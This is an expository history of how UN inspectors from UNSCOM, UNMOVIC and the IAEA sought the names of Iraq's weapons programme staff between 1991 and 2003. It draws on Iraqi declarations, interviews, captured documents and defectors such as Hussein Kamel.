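# Iraq's Lists of Weapons Programme Personnel and the UN Inspectors, 1991–2003

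## The inspection bodies and why they wanted names

From 1991 to 2003, United Nations inspectors tried to account for Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and long-range missile programmes, all of which the UN Security Council had banned after the Gulf War. They also tried to find out who had worked on these programmes. On 28 December 2002, the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi government body that dealt with the inspectors, gave them a list of over 500 people from the four programmes, according to a press statement issued that day by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2002).

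Twelve days later Hans Blix, who headed the inspections of everything except the nuclear programme, told the Security Council that his part of the list was "an inadequate response". He said in his *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* (2003) that he did not feel the Iraqi side had made a serious effort. By the end of the month he had reported in *An Update on Inspection* (2003) that Iraq had listed some 400 people in his three fields, while UN records held over 3,500. The terms under which Iraq agreed to disarm in 1991 had not required a list of people.

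### Resolution 687 and the first inspectors

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out in February 1991. The UN Security Council set the terms of the formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687* of 3 April 1991. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the laboratories, plants and parts associated with these weapons. Another paragraph of the resolution covered nuclear weapons and the material for making them. Inspectors called all of these proscribed programmes.

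Iraq first had fifteen days to declare the "locations, amounts and types" of everything the Council had banned. Inspectors would then visit the declared places, and any others they chose, to verify the declaration. Iraq would surrender the weapons for destruction, and long-term monitoring would follow to prevent it from secretly starting again. The stages up to the surrender of the weapons were planned to take about three months. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done what was required, so Baghdad had a reason to finish quickly.

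The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and gave the nuclear programme to the IAEA, which already had inspectors and routines for inspecting nuclear plants in many countries under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No international inspection system existed in UNSCOM's three fields in 1991, and the commission began with no more than a dozen officers and experts at its headquarters, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. The IAEA made its first inspection in May 1991, and UNSCOM followed in June.

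The disarmament paragraphs of resolution 687 did not oblige Iraq to name anyone. The Council listed research facilities among the things to be eliminated but did not mention researchers. The only weapons "personnel" in the text are foreign trainers and technicians, whom other states had to keep from working for Iraq. The inspectors did have a right to ask, because Iraq agreed in an exchange of letters in May 1991 that they could conduct interviews and copy records.

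Iraq submitted its first declarations on 18 April 1991, according to the chronology in the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, and the first inspections showed that they were incomplete. In August the Council responded with resolution 707, demanding "full, final and complete disclosure" of all the proscribed programmes. From 1992 Iraq produced a series of documents to meet that demand, and inspectors came to call each one a full, final and complete declaration, or FFCD. Despite its name, an FFCD was Iraq's own account of its past at a given date, and each new one added to or rearranged the last. The biological FFCD of 1992, for instance, described a purely defensive programme, but three years later Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive one.

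UNMOVIC later listed seven likely reasons why Iraq had held back, but could not tell which mattered most. Several concern equipment. Iraq wanted to save machinery from destruction and perhaps to resume some of the work. Two relate directly to names. Iraq wanted to protect the identities of the senior figures who had directed the programmes, and it feared that other states would use the inspections to gather intelligence.

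### Unilateral destruction

According to Iraq's account, as reported in UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel ordered the secret destruction of weapons and related items in early July 1991, when inspectors were already working in the country. Kamel was the president's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons industries. Inspectors call the episode unilateral destruction because Iraq acted alone, although resolution 687 required international supervision. Iraq did not admit to it until March 1992.

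Richard Butler, then UNSCOM's chairman, told the Security Council in June 1998 that Iraq had declared 48 operational missiles and kept back 85. It had declared 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and empty, and kept back 46,000. It had declared none of its biological weapons. These figures come from an unofficial copy of his briefing, *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (1998).

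Iraq said that it had only wanted to get rid of things that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM". UNSCOM believed that Iraq had destroyed the weapons in a way that would hide their existence and, to some extent, how far the programmes had got. The evidence on the biological programme supports UNSCOM's view. Iraq later acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to conceal the rest of that programme, and it had converted the main production plant to civilian use as a disguise.

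Whatever the motive, the destruction ruined the inspectors' arithmetic. Their basic tool was the material balance, a sum like that of a stock-keeper:

*made or imported = used in war + lost + destroyed under supervision + destroyed unilaterally + still held*

Inspectors wanted to show that the last term of the equation, the weapons Iraq still had, was zero. They could count the weapons they had destroyed themselves, but they needed records of those Iraq had destroyed on its own. In November 1997 Iraq wrote to the Security Council that it had carried out this destruction "entirely unrecorded" (quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' copy of the same briefing, 2008). Iraq could therefore have counted hidden weapons as destroyed. The problem was worse for biological weapons, because UNSCOM had no firm figure for either side of the equation.

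Inspectors fell back on debris, aerial photographs and witnesses, who were not always reliable. Iraq said that it had blown up some missile launchers at Bismayah in July 1991, and took UNSCOM's experts to the spot. Photographs from the time showed no such activity there. Iraq then changed the date to October. For six years, until August 1997, it coached its staff to support the false version in interviews with UNSCOM.

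Inspectors would have preferred documents to testimony. Iraq maintained that most of the documents no longer existed, but UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) calls that claim often false, since inspectors had found some of the missing papers themselves and Iraq had later produced others. The largest batch came to light after Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. In 1999 UNSCOM still thought that Iraq held relevant papers and that their release was the best hope of a full picture.

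Iraq held that the inspectors should prove their suspicions. In August 1998 it declared that UNSCOM must either demonstrate that Iraq retained banned items or certify that Iraq had met its obligations. UNSCOM refused, saying that Iraq controlled access to the most basic information. Blix argued similarly in January 2003 that an accused person may go free for lack of evidence, but a state that has used such weapons must present solid evidence that they are gone. Resolution 687 supports the inspectors' position, since it puts the duty to declare on Iraq. But a government that had destroyed its weapons and kept no papers could offer only scrap metal and the people who were there as evidence.

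### From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC

Disputes over access took up most of UNSCOM's last years, and Iraq suspended cooperation in August 1998. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began three days of air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back. Press reports had alleged that the United States used UNSCOM's inspections for spying, and the commission's staffing made the charge hard to dispel. Over 40 of the roughly 60 people in its New York office in 1998 were experts on loan from governments. UNMOVIC conceded that it had sometimes been difficult to show that such people answered only to the commission.

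A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, UNMOVIC, by resolution 1284. The vote was 11 to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's three fields, and the IAEA kept the nuclear field. Blix, who had directed the first nuclear inspections in 1991 as head of the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's chairman. UNMOVIC's staff, unlike UNSCOM's, were UN employees, as UNMOVIC (2003) stressed in its publicity.

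Under resolution 1284, UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's archives and could check a new list of names against them. It merged files that UNSCOM had kept separate by weapon type into one central database. In 1991 the Council had demanded access to places, equipment, records and vehicles. Resolution 1284 also required Iraq to give access to "all officials and other persons" under its authority whom UNMOVIC wished to interview.

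Iraq refused to admit the new body for nearly three years. It agreed to let it in in September 2002, under pressure from the United States and others and after appeals from Arab states and the UN Secretary-General.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 April 1991 | Security Council adopts resolution 687 |
| 18 April 1991 | Iraq submits its first declarations |
| May–June 1991 | IAEA and UNSCOM begin inspections |
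| Summer 1991 | Iraq secretly destroys weapons and materials |
| 15 August 1991 | Council demands full disclosure in resolution 707 |
| March 1992 | Iraq admits the unilateral destruction |
| May–June 1992 | Iraq submits its first FFCDs |
| November 1993 | Iraq accepts long-term monitoring |
| 1 July 1995 | Iraq admits an offensive biological weapons programme |
| August 1995 | Hussein Kamel defects; Iraq hands over hidden documents |
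| 16 December 1998 | Inspectors leave Iraq |
| 17 December 1999 | Council creates UNMOVIC by resolution 1284 |
| 8 November 2002 | Council adopts resolution 1441 |
| 27 November 2002 | Inspections resume |
| 7 December 2002 | Iraq submits a new declaration of about 12,000 pages |
| 12 December 2002 | Blix asks Iraq for names |
| 28 December 2002 | Iraq delivers its list |
| 9 January 2003 | Blix calls the list inadequate |
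| 18 March 2003 | UN withdraws its inspectors |
| 19 March 2003 | War begins |

The last two dates are from Blix's *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003).

### What the names were for

Resolution 1441 entitled the inspectors to ask for names, and Blix explained in his briefings that winter how he meant to use them. The most obvious use, which he described to the Council in his *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (2002), was to call in some of those listed for interviews. Interviews had been an important source before. UNSCOM had learned from them who reported to whom, which establishments worked together and who else had taken part. When accounts conflicted, inspectors knew where to look next. Even an incomplete list can be useful, since a few dozen well-placed witnesses can provide a lot of information,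 but a government that draws up the list can leave off the people who know most.

Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, also argued that if Iraq had no documents to show, it should at least produce the managers, scientists and engineers who had done the work and let them describe it. For the unilateral destruction, these witnesses would include the people who had moved the warheads or set the charges. Iraq supplied many such names in early 2003, according to his 7 March report.

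Blix also said that if Iraq could show that its former weapons staff had moved to permitted work, this could bring "a measure of support" to its claim that the programmes had ceased. He offered this partly as a reply to Iraqi complaints that the request for names was a spying operation, and it is the one use of the list that could have directly helped Iraq's case. A weapons programme needs specialists, so if all the known ones are demonstrably making medicines or teaching chemistry, few are left to staff a secret programme. This reasoning works only if someone checks the jobs and the list covers nearly everyone, because a small team of unlisted specialists would not show up. A civilian employer is not a guarantee either. In 1990 Iraq's military industries took over a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and used it to produce biological warfare agents.

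A list of people is in some ways harder to check than a list of sites or materials. A factory stays in one place, where aircraft can photograph it. Inspectors can weigh chemicals and count missiles, and close the entry once they have destroyed them. A chemist's knowledge outlasts the laboratory, which makes the chemist worth interviewing but means that inspectors can never cross the name off. People also change jobs and leave the country. The National Monitoring Directorate largely controlled the inspectors' access to personnel, and Iraq often claimed that the people they asked for were dead or abroad.

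It is also less clear who belongs on the list, because missiles could be judged against a range limit of 150 kilometres, but whether someone "worked on the programme" is a matter of judgement. Factories that made ordinary ammunition also made casings for chemical bombs, and one state construction company built almost all the weapons facilities. Inspectors and Iraqi officials often argued over what was relevant to a proscribed programme, and a list of staff raises the same question about each person.

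Blix told the Council that Iraqi officials had sat in on some past interviews and interrupted, and that the person being interviewed had been "clearly intimidated" by them. Because the government had compiled the lists, anyone named on them could assume that it knew whom the inspectors might call. UNSCOM had shipped missile remains out of Iraq for analysis in 1997, after a three-month standoff. The Council authorised UNMOVIC to take interviewees and their families abroad as well, but Blix said he could not take anyone out of Iraq without their consent.

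## How UNSCOM collected names, 1991–1998

By the time its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, UNSCOM had on file most of the 3,500 names that Blix cited in January 2003. Iraq had never given it a staff list. UNSCOM took some names from Iraq's declarations and some from interviews, but when UNMOVIC later counted the names in the chemical field by source, it found that most had come from papers.

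### What Iraq had to disclose about its staff

*Security Council resolution 707 (1991)* demanded that Iraq fully disclose "all aspects" of its weapons programmes. It did not ask for names, though a government acting in good faith might have volunteered them, since it is hard to describe all aspects of a programme without saying who ran it. The resolution also ordered Iraq to answer inspectors' questions fully and promptly, which was more useful in practice. Inspectors could ask who had run a laboratory, and Iraq had to reply, but they had to know about the laboratory first.

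Two months later, in *Resolution 715 (1991)*, the Council approved two plans for long-term monitoring of Iraq, one by UNSCOM and one by the IAEA. The monitors had to ensure that civilian industry did not return to weapons work. UNSCOM's plan dealt mostly with sites, materials and equipment. According to the United Nations, the plan also required Iraq to accept "the inspectors and all other personnel" whom UNSCOM designated, but these were the UN's own staff.

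UNSCOM set out the detailed requirements in annexes, which it revised in its *Plan for Future Ongoing Monitoring and Verification of Iraq's Compliance* (1995). For each chemical site, Iraq had to give the owner, activities, funding sources, and a scale diagram with coordinates to the nearest second. The chemical annex contains no question about staff. The biological annex covers equipment down to the rubber gloves for safety cabinets, but on staff it requires only "the number of scientifically trained personnel and their main areas of responsibility", which Iraq could provide without naming anyone.

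UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* recommends checking whether a site's staffing, budget, design and equipment fit its declared purpose, and a headcount helps with this. Iraq had to update its figures every January and July, so inspectors might also have noticed a sudden rise in the number of microbiologists at a vaccine plant. But a headcount did not identify the staff, so inspectors could not use it to choose people to interview or find out where they had worked before 1991. Iraq also refused to accept long-term monitoring until November 1993, and the regular site declarations began only in 1994.

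UNSCOM's expectations may explain part of the gap. In 1991 most people involved thought the commission would need a year or less, and its first job was to find and destroy weapons. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes how the inspectors later collected information "just in case", much of which nobody used. A roster of every employee might also have gone unused in 1992, when UNSCOM had few records to check it against.

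### Names in Iraq's declarations

Iraq named people in its declarations, including about 200 in the chemical field, according to UNMOVIC's *Interlinks between Iraq's Weapons Programmes*. UNMOVIC estimated that 1,500 to 2,000 people had worked directly on chemical weapons from 1981 to 1991, so Iraq had named 10 to 13 per cent of them.

The low figure does not by itself prove that Iraq was hiding people. UNMOVIC counted about 60 specialists with doctorates, 200 engineers and 600 technicians among the chemical staff. An official who took "personnel involved in the programme" to mean scientists and engineers would have listed about 260 people, not far from the 200 Iraq named. Such a list would still have been of limited use to the inspectors, because the technicians ran the equipment and could have told them a good deal about what it had produced. UNMOVIC does not say how many of the 200 people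 Iraq named belonged to each grade. Iraq had reasons both to read the question narrowly and to omit names deliberately, and without that breakdown it is hard to tell which it did.

Once Iraq had declared a name, it could not easily deny later that the person had been involved, and inspectors could ask for an interview without first having to prove the connection. But Iraq chose the names, and its choice depended on how much of the programme it was admitting to at the time. In 1991 it declared a single site, at Salman Pak, as its biological warfare establishment, and said that only research had gone on there. That account left out anyone who had produced biological agent elsewhere. UNMOVIC eventually found that about 30 facilities had contributed to the biological programme in some way, several of them by supplying trained staff.

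The declarations improved after August 1995, having been thin and often false until then. The later ones were very long, and Iraq explained that it had reconstructed some of the contents from memory or by calculating backwards because it had destroyed the papers. In 2007, UNMOVIC thought that much of the later material was accurate. That judgement covers only what Iraq wrote down, however, and an accurate declaration can still leave out most of the staff. UNSCOM's monitoring also started from these data, and the United Nations (1994) warned that any doubt about their accuracy or completeness would carry over into the monitoring.

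### Names from interviews

An interviewer can get names by asking people who their boss was and who worked in the next laboratory. The answers also help establish when people worked there, which proved important for the Al Hazen Ibn Al Haitham Institute. Iraq set up the institute in 1974, nominally under the Ministry of Higher Education but in practice under the security services. Its chemists made laboratory quantities of mustard gas and the nerve agents tabun and sarin. In 1978 Iraq closed the institute and jailed some of its staff for scientific fraud.

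Iraq told the inspectors that the institute had no direct link with the country's later chemical and biological weapons work. UNSCOM learned otherwise by interviewing former employees. According to UNMOVIC's *The Chemical Weapons Programme*, other organisations had taken over the equipment and most of the personnel of two of the institute's centres, one chemical and one biological, and the work had continued. Because the institute had formally closed, UNSCOM could trace the work only by asking where the institute's staff had gone.

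People also joined the programme from places that had no part in it. UNMOVIC found no evidence that the army's Central Military Medical Laboratory had worked on chemical weapons, but several of its staff moved to the chemical weapons laboratories after 1981. Inspectors would have missed these people if they had only listed suspect organisations and looked for their employees, without tracing individual careers.

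UNMOVIC openly described the problems with interviews as a source. Inspectors often asked vague questions in the hope of learning something useful, and seldom did. Some recordings were inaudible, and when inspectors compared notes afterwards, they found that they had understood the same answers differently. Two translators often read the same document differently.

Personal names are especially easy to garble in these conditions because there is no single way to write an Arabic name in Latin letters. Even Hussein Kamel, the most famous defector from the programmes, appears as "Kamal" in UNSCOM (1999) and "Kamel" in UNMOVIC's papers. He was too well known for this to cause confusion, but with a technician whom a witness had mentioned once in passing, the inspectors could easily have opened two entries for one person or merged two people with similar names.

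Witnesses were also at risk if they made a mistake or embarrassed the regime, and UNMOVIC describes a delicate balance between getting information from them and endangering them. Naming a colleague whom Iraq had not declared was one such mistake. A cautious witness would have stuck to people already on the official record, so interviews probably worked better for confirming and placing known names than for finding unknown ones. The coached testimony about the missile launchers at Bismayah shows that several witnesses could agree and all be wrong.

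### The Muthanna telephone directory and other papers

Iraq's main chemical weapons complex was the Muthanna State Establishment, near Samarra. It carried out research, production and storage, and about 1,000 people worked there between 1987 and 1989. UNMOVIC's *Interlinks* chapter explains how the inspectors identified the staff. Iraq had declared 200 people, and the inspectors identified another 1,400 names from documents that Iraq had provided or that inspectors had found. These included Muthanna's telephone directory, correspondence, reports on the programme's science, production and finances, and records of meetings of the ruling Ba'ath party.

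Iraq had tried to hide the evidence. At the sites that had produced biological agents, for example, it took away documents before the inspectors arrived, altered the equipment and prepared cover stories. But an official ordered to remove weapons records will look for production logs and bomb designs, and may overlook other papers that contain names. A telephone directory looks harmless, and there is probably a copy in every office with a telephone. The party keeps the minutes of its meetings, and the plant's managers may not know where they are. Both the sender and the recipient of a letter may have a copy.

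Names were harder still to hide because they appeared in so many records. A chemist who worked at Muthanna for five years might appear in a directory, several laboratory reports, a list of people at a party meeting and a letter asking for spare parts. To hide him, Iraq had to find every one of these papers, because the inspectors needed only one. Iraq destroyed a great many records in 1991, but its factories and ruling party could not operate without any. It also went on using many of the same people and plants after 1991.

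Each foreign purchase also left what UNMOVIC calls "fingerprints" in ministries, factories and banks, many of them abroad and out of Iraq's reach. Over 200 foreign suppliers sold Iraq important equipment and materials for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 foreign branches of banks handled payments. The files on a deal could include letters to the supplier and notes of meetings, which usually show who wrote them and who attended.

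Papers written for another purpose rarely explain what a person did. A directory lists the head of nerve agent production alongside the employee who ordered furniture. It is more likely to include people with an office and a telephone than workers at the reactors, and it shows the staff at one moment, so it omits anyone who left the year before. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq also gave the inspectors forged and misleading documents, and drafts and private notes that could be mistaken for final versions.

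The directory also listed only Muthanna's own staff. The core staff were officers of the army's Chemical Corps, some of whom had trained in the United States, the Soviet Union or Egypt. Young chemists and engineers joined them, along with technicians from the oil refineries, weapons specialists from the air force and toxicologists from the army's medical service. Hundreds more people at other establishments designed munitions, bought raw materials or put up buildings for the programme, and their names would have been in their own employers' files. A foreign degree was a poor guide to who was involved. About 80 per cent of the programme's doctorate holders had studied or trained abroad, but the weapons programmes recruited only a few of the many Iraqis who had done so.

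If the 200 declared names and the 1,400 others do not overlap, the inspectors had about 1,600 names, or at least 80 per cent of the 1,500 to 2,000 people they thought had worked in the programme. This percentage overstates their coverage because they based their estimate of the total on the same declarations, interviews and documents that gave them the names. If the 1,600 included clerks and drivers who had nothing to do with weapons, the coverage of people who did would be lower still.

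A little under half of the 3,500 names come from the chemical programme. UNMOVIC thought only about 100 people had worked directly on biological weapons, perhaps 25 of them in key positions. Most of the remaining names presumably belonged to the missile programme and to the factories that supplied all three fields, though UNMOVIC gives no count for them. It estimated that Project 144, which modified imported Scud missiles to fly further, employed hundreds of people. It called the total for missiles a matter of conjecture, because missile work was not banned as such and because a maintenance battalion and other field units had also supported the banned work.

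### The car park stand-off of September 1991

The inspectors sometimes had to physically struggle for documents. The best-known case is a nuclear inspection in Baghdad in late September 1991, led by David Kay of the IAEA. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, his team found many documents on Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons, and Iraqi officials confiscated some of them. When the team refused to hand over a second set, the officials would not let the inspectors leave with those papers, and the team spent four days in the car park. Iraq gave way after the President of the Security Council issued a statement threatening enforcement action.

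UNSCOM's chronology describes the papers only by subject and does not list personnel records among them. They probably contained names, since UNMOVIC found that the documents of a weapons programme normally include details of the people involved. But the papers mattered to the inspectors mainly as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme that Iraq had denied, and any names were incidental.

During the stand-off, on 24 September, the Council's President reiterated that UNSCOM alone would judge which documents, sites and materials were subject to inspection. This ruling mattered for names because staff lists and party minutes do not look like weapons documents, and Iraq could otherwise have refused to hand them over as irrelevant. Iraq kept using that argument anyway. UNSCOM complained in 1999 that Iraq claimed either that documents had vanished or that they had nothing to do with the commission's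 work.

Inspectors could not always keep the documents they found. In July 1998 they discovered one showing that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and did not return it, although the Security Council demanded it back. UNMOVIC later doubted that even fast, well-targeted inspections could stop a government from hiding or destroying documents.

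### The Haidar Farm papers

UNSCOM received thousands of pages of papers from Haidar Farm after Hussein Kamel fled Iraq in August 1995. It concluded from these papers, and from Iraq's admissions in the following months, that Iraq had badly misled it for four years, and it withdrew some of its earlier favourable findings.

It is harder to say how many people the inspectors learned of from the Haidar Farm papers. UNMOVIC counted 1,400 extra names for the chemical programme from documents of all origins, with no separate figure for the farm. Its sources included scientific and production reports, and a large archive of weapons papers would contain many of these, so a good part of the names may well have come from the farm.

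In 1995 the inspectors had to widen the range of workplaces in which they looked for staff. In July, before Kamel left, Iraq had admitted producing biological agents at Al Hakam, a plant it had presented as civilian. After he left, it admitted production at two more sites, the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and an agricultural and water research centre at Fudaliyah. Inspectors had been visiting the vaccine plant since September 1991 and had classed it as legitimate. They therefore had no reason to treat its microbiologists as weapons personnel, and may have overlooked some of the people they most needed to question.

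UNSCOM judged that Iraq had handed over only certain categories of document and kept others. The names in the papers were therefore a filtered sample, although whoever chose the documents was probably thinking about weapons and not about the lists of recipients at the top of each memorandum. The volume of papers was also a problem because UNSCOM was short of translators who knew both the technical terms and Iraqi usage, and inspectors could not use the names in untranslated papers to choose whom to interview. UNMOVIC reckoned that carefully cross-checking the translations would have taken an enormous amount of time.

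### How UNSCOM stored the names

UNSCOM expected to close within about a year and had not planned to keep an archive. It had no proper system for registering thousands of papers, photographs, maps and computer files, so it improvised one as they came in. According to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM did not store, sort or retrieve material well, and some documents were lost, misplaced or stolen. Inspectors in Baghdad could not always get the data they needed to prepare for a visit. During an evacuation in the autumn of 1998, UNSCOM destroyed the hard drives in its Baghdad computers because it could not take them out.

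UNSCOM kept separate files for each weapon type, which UNMOVIC later merged, and this was a particular handicap in keeping track of people. Muthanna was a chemical weapons plant, but the first biological research group started there with the plant's staff and equipment, and the plant also helped to develop a missile fuel. The same chemist could therefore belong in the chemical, biological and missile files. Occasionally an inspection team arrived at what it believed was a new site and found that another team inspected it regularly. Teams could easily have made the same mistake with witnesses.

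Inspectors must have done much of the cross-referencing from memory. Most of them were on loan from governments and went home after a mission, and it was not always possible to send the same people back. UNMOVIC notes that new inspectors spent much of their time learning about particular facilities and Iraqi personnel. An inspector who had interviewed a Muthanna engineer three times would notice at once that his name was missing from a report, while a newcomer would have to find that out from the files.

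UNSCOM uncovered Iraq's work on VX, a nerve agent, by combining several sources. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research on it. Inspectors then found purchase records for large quantities of the ingredients and, in document searches, some papers on the work. Interviews with scientists and technicians, for which inspectors needed to know whom to question, helped them identify what was missing from Iraq's account. Defectors and former suppliers provided more information. In 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes. UNMOVIC concluded that only a combination of methods could have uncovered the activity.

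The figure of over 3,500 therefore comes from files of uneven quality, which inspectors had compiled over seven years for purposes other than counting people. It was far larger than anything Iraq had declared, but it was not a verified staff roll and may have included duplicates and people with only a slight connection to the weapons.

### Iraq's complaint of espionage

Iraq objected that a few governments strongly influenced UNSCOM and that the commission cared more about collecting intelligence, possibly for hostile use, than about disarmament. For a time Iraq banned American inspectors. It also complained that the inspectors would ask for more no matter what it supplied, so the sanctions would never end.

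Iraq's complaint had more force when inspectors asked about staff than when they asked about equipment, because a foreign intelligence service could use an engineer's name, speciality and workplace to recruit or kill him. The complaint was also partly a tactic, since Iraq was hiding a great deal in the early 1990s and stood to gain from discrediting the inspectors.

Iraq's suspicion that UNSCOM's information would reach other governments had some basis. Governments gave UNSCOM information on sites and on some personnel, and a government that gives information usually hopes to get some back. UNSCOM encrypted part of its traffic between Baghdad and New York, mainly to stop Iraq from listening in, with a system it had obtained with a member state's help. The countries with the best code-breakers concerned Iraq most, but UNMOVIC says that protection against them was "not so essential", though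 UNSCOM sent its most sensitive material by messenger.

UNMOVIC tried to answer the complaint by changing the rules. One office would receive all intelligence from governments, except what went directly to the chairman, and UNMOVIC would send nothing back to them. This made it easier to argue that an Iraqi scientist's name would stay with the UN. UNMOVIC accepted that the rule had a drawback, since governments that got no feedback on their intelligence may have withheld some information.

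## Defectors as a check on names, and names as a check on defectors

Some of the information that governments passed to the inspectors came from Iraqi defectors. Iraq chose the names in its declarations but could not control what a defector told his hosts. He might mention a colleague or a whole project that Iraq had left out, or he might invent one. His former colleagues could have exposed a false account, but most were still in Iraq, out of reach of foreign intelligence officers.

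### The engineer of 1991

In May 1991, while the first nuclear inspectors were in Iraq, an Iraqi slipped out of the country. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two of the inspectors, reports that he claimed to have been an electrical engineer on a huge project to enrich uranium with electromagnets. A bomb needs uranium with a far higher share of the light isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium has. Iraq's machines, called calutrons, shot a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes landed in separate pockets. The United States had used calutrons for its first bombs and then dropped them as inefficient. American analysts therefore assumed that Iraq was using centrifuges, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991).

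Accounts of his escape differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* (1991) described a senior scientist who had driven to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq. Project Syndicate's *Inspecting Iraq* names him as Ibrahim Bawi and says he drove to an American air base in Turkey after Iraq refused to let him transfer out of the programme. Washington had wanted to keep the defection secret. One official feared that Baghdad would now closely watch its remaining nuclear scientists and make them harder to contact.

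The inspectors could test his story against a site they had already visited. Iraq said the plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, made transformers. But *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) recounts that the first team had noticed its electricity supply was far too large for that. Veterans of the American calutron programme now studied the team's photographs. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) added that the main building had none of the metal-shaping or winding equipment a transformer factory needs. In a workshop beside the Tuwaitha nuclear centre, which Iraq described first as a truck depot and then as a machine shop, inspectors found that one of the overhead cranes was strongly magnetised.

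Satellite photographs also showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as the first team left. In late June a second team chased the discs from one military camp to another and photographed nearly a hundred lorries carrying them away. The discs were calutron magnets, and on 7 July Iraq declared the calutron programme.

The defector deserves some of the credit. Davis and Kay write that his testimony made it much easier to piece the evidence together. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), Kay attributed the breakthrough to luck, because the photo interpreter who noticed the discs remembered similar shapes from another site he had studied during the bombing. The two accounts are compatible, since the photographs showed the inspectors where to go and the defector could explain what the objects were for.

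He was less reliable on how far the work had got. The New York Times reported that he said the machines were ready to make bomb-grade uranium. The inspectors learned that 8 of the 70 machines planned for Tarmiya's main hall had been running when the war began. Iraq declared an output of about 600 grams, enriched on average to 4 per cent, while a bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Iraq may have understated its output, and the officials who briefed the newspaper may have exaggerated what he said.

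These accounts describe what he said about machines and sites but do not mention any colleagues. An engineer on one project could in any case have known only a small part of a workforce that Davis and Kay put at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. In late September the New York Times reported that inspectors still had not identified Iraq's chief nuclear scientist.

By then at least three Iraqis with detailed knowledge of the nuclear programme had fled to allied intelligence agencies. According to a Pentagon official, a tip from one of them led David Kay's team to the Baghdad building and room that held the papers that led to the car park stand-off. Thorne reports that these included organisation charts and payrolls. Such records covered far more people than the defector could have met, and the inspectors could use them without having to trust him.

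The inspectors did not control the flow of information from defectors. The US Defense Department led the questioning of the engineer and kept him in protective custody. Kay recalled that officials in Washington decided what they could release, partly because they thought the UN and the IAEA could not keep secrets, and then sent the same briefers first to New York and then to Vienna. When the information came from a human source, they might share the conclusions without revealing the source. An inspector who received a name this way could look it up in the files but could not ask how the source knew the person.

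### Hussein Kamel in Amman

UN inspectors could directly question Hussein Kamel, the defector who had been in charge of Iraq's weapons industries since early 1987. On the evening of 22 August 1995, about two weeks after he reached Jordan, he talked in Amman for about three hours with Rolf Ekeus, then the head of UNSCOM, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich, an UNSCOM missile specialist. A member of the Jordanian royal court interpreted. Smidovich's record of the conversation is UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995).

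Kamel named about a dozen people, nearly all heads of projects. For chemical weapons, he named a General Faise as the man responsible, Imad al-Ani as a VX specialist who had since moved to civilian work, and a General Nazar as director of Muthanna. He also mentioned a man from Muthanna who now ran a glass factory, but could not recall his name. He therefore mentioned only four people from a staff of well over a thousand. The note gives most of them a single name, as Smidovich heard it through the interpreter, so an inspector would have needed the person's post or workplace to find the right entry in a list.

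Some of Kamel's answers are worth less because his questioners supplied them. He could not remember who had been the superior of Taha, a leading biological weapons scientist, and agreed when Smidovich suggested Hindawi. When Ekeus asked whether Iraq had filled 25 missile warheads with biological agents, Kamel said yes. UNSCOM's officials needed to check what they already had, but an interviewee who wants to please will also agree with a suggested figure. The information Kamel volunteered is more informative. He said that the industries' staff had been told to take documents home, and that a special guard unit was hiding two Scud launchers in the same place as computer disks on the nuclear programme. He said Saddam Hussein's son Qusay was among those who knew where.

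Iraq insisted that it had developed its centrifuges at Tuwaitha. Kamel said that the main centre was Rashdiyah, a former Agriculture Ministry site, and that nobody from the nuclear department at Tuwaitha had been connected with the project. The IAEA already suspected Rashdiyah. If Kamel was right, even a complete staff list for Tuwaitha could have misled inspectors by leaving out every centrifuge specialist.

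Kamel also said that he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons and that Iraq had no biological weapons or missiles left, though it had kept missile blueprints and moulds. He first said that the biological weapons were destroyed after inspections began, but when Smidovich objected that inspectors had found no traces of this, he said that it had happened before they came. He gave no quantities, so UNSCOM could not use his account to fill the gap in its material balance. After the 2003 invasion the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological weapons, but in 1995 UNSCOM had only Kamel's word for this, and he had spent years running the programmes it was investigating.

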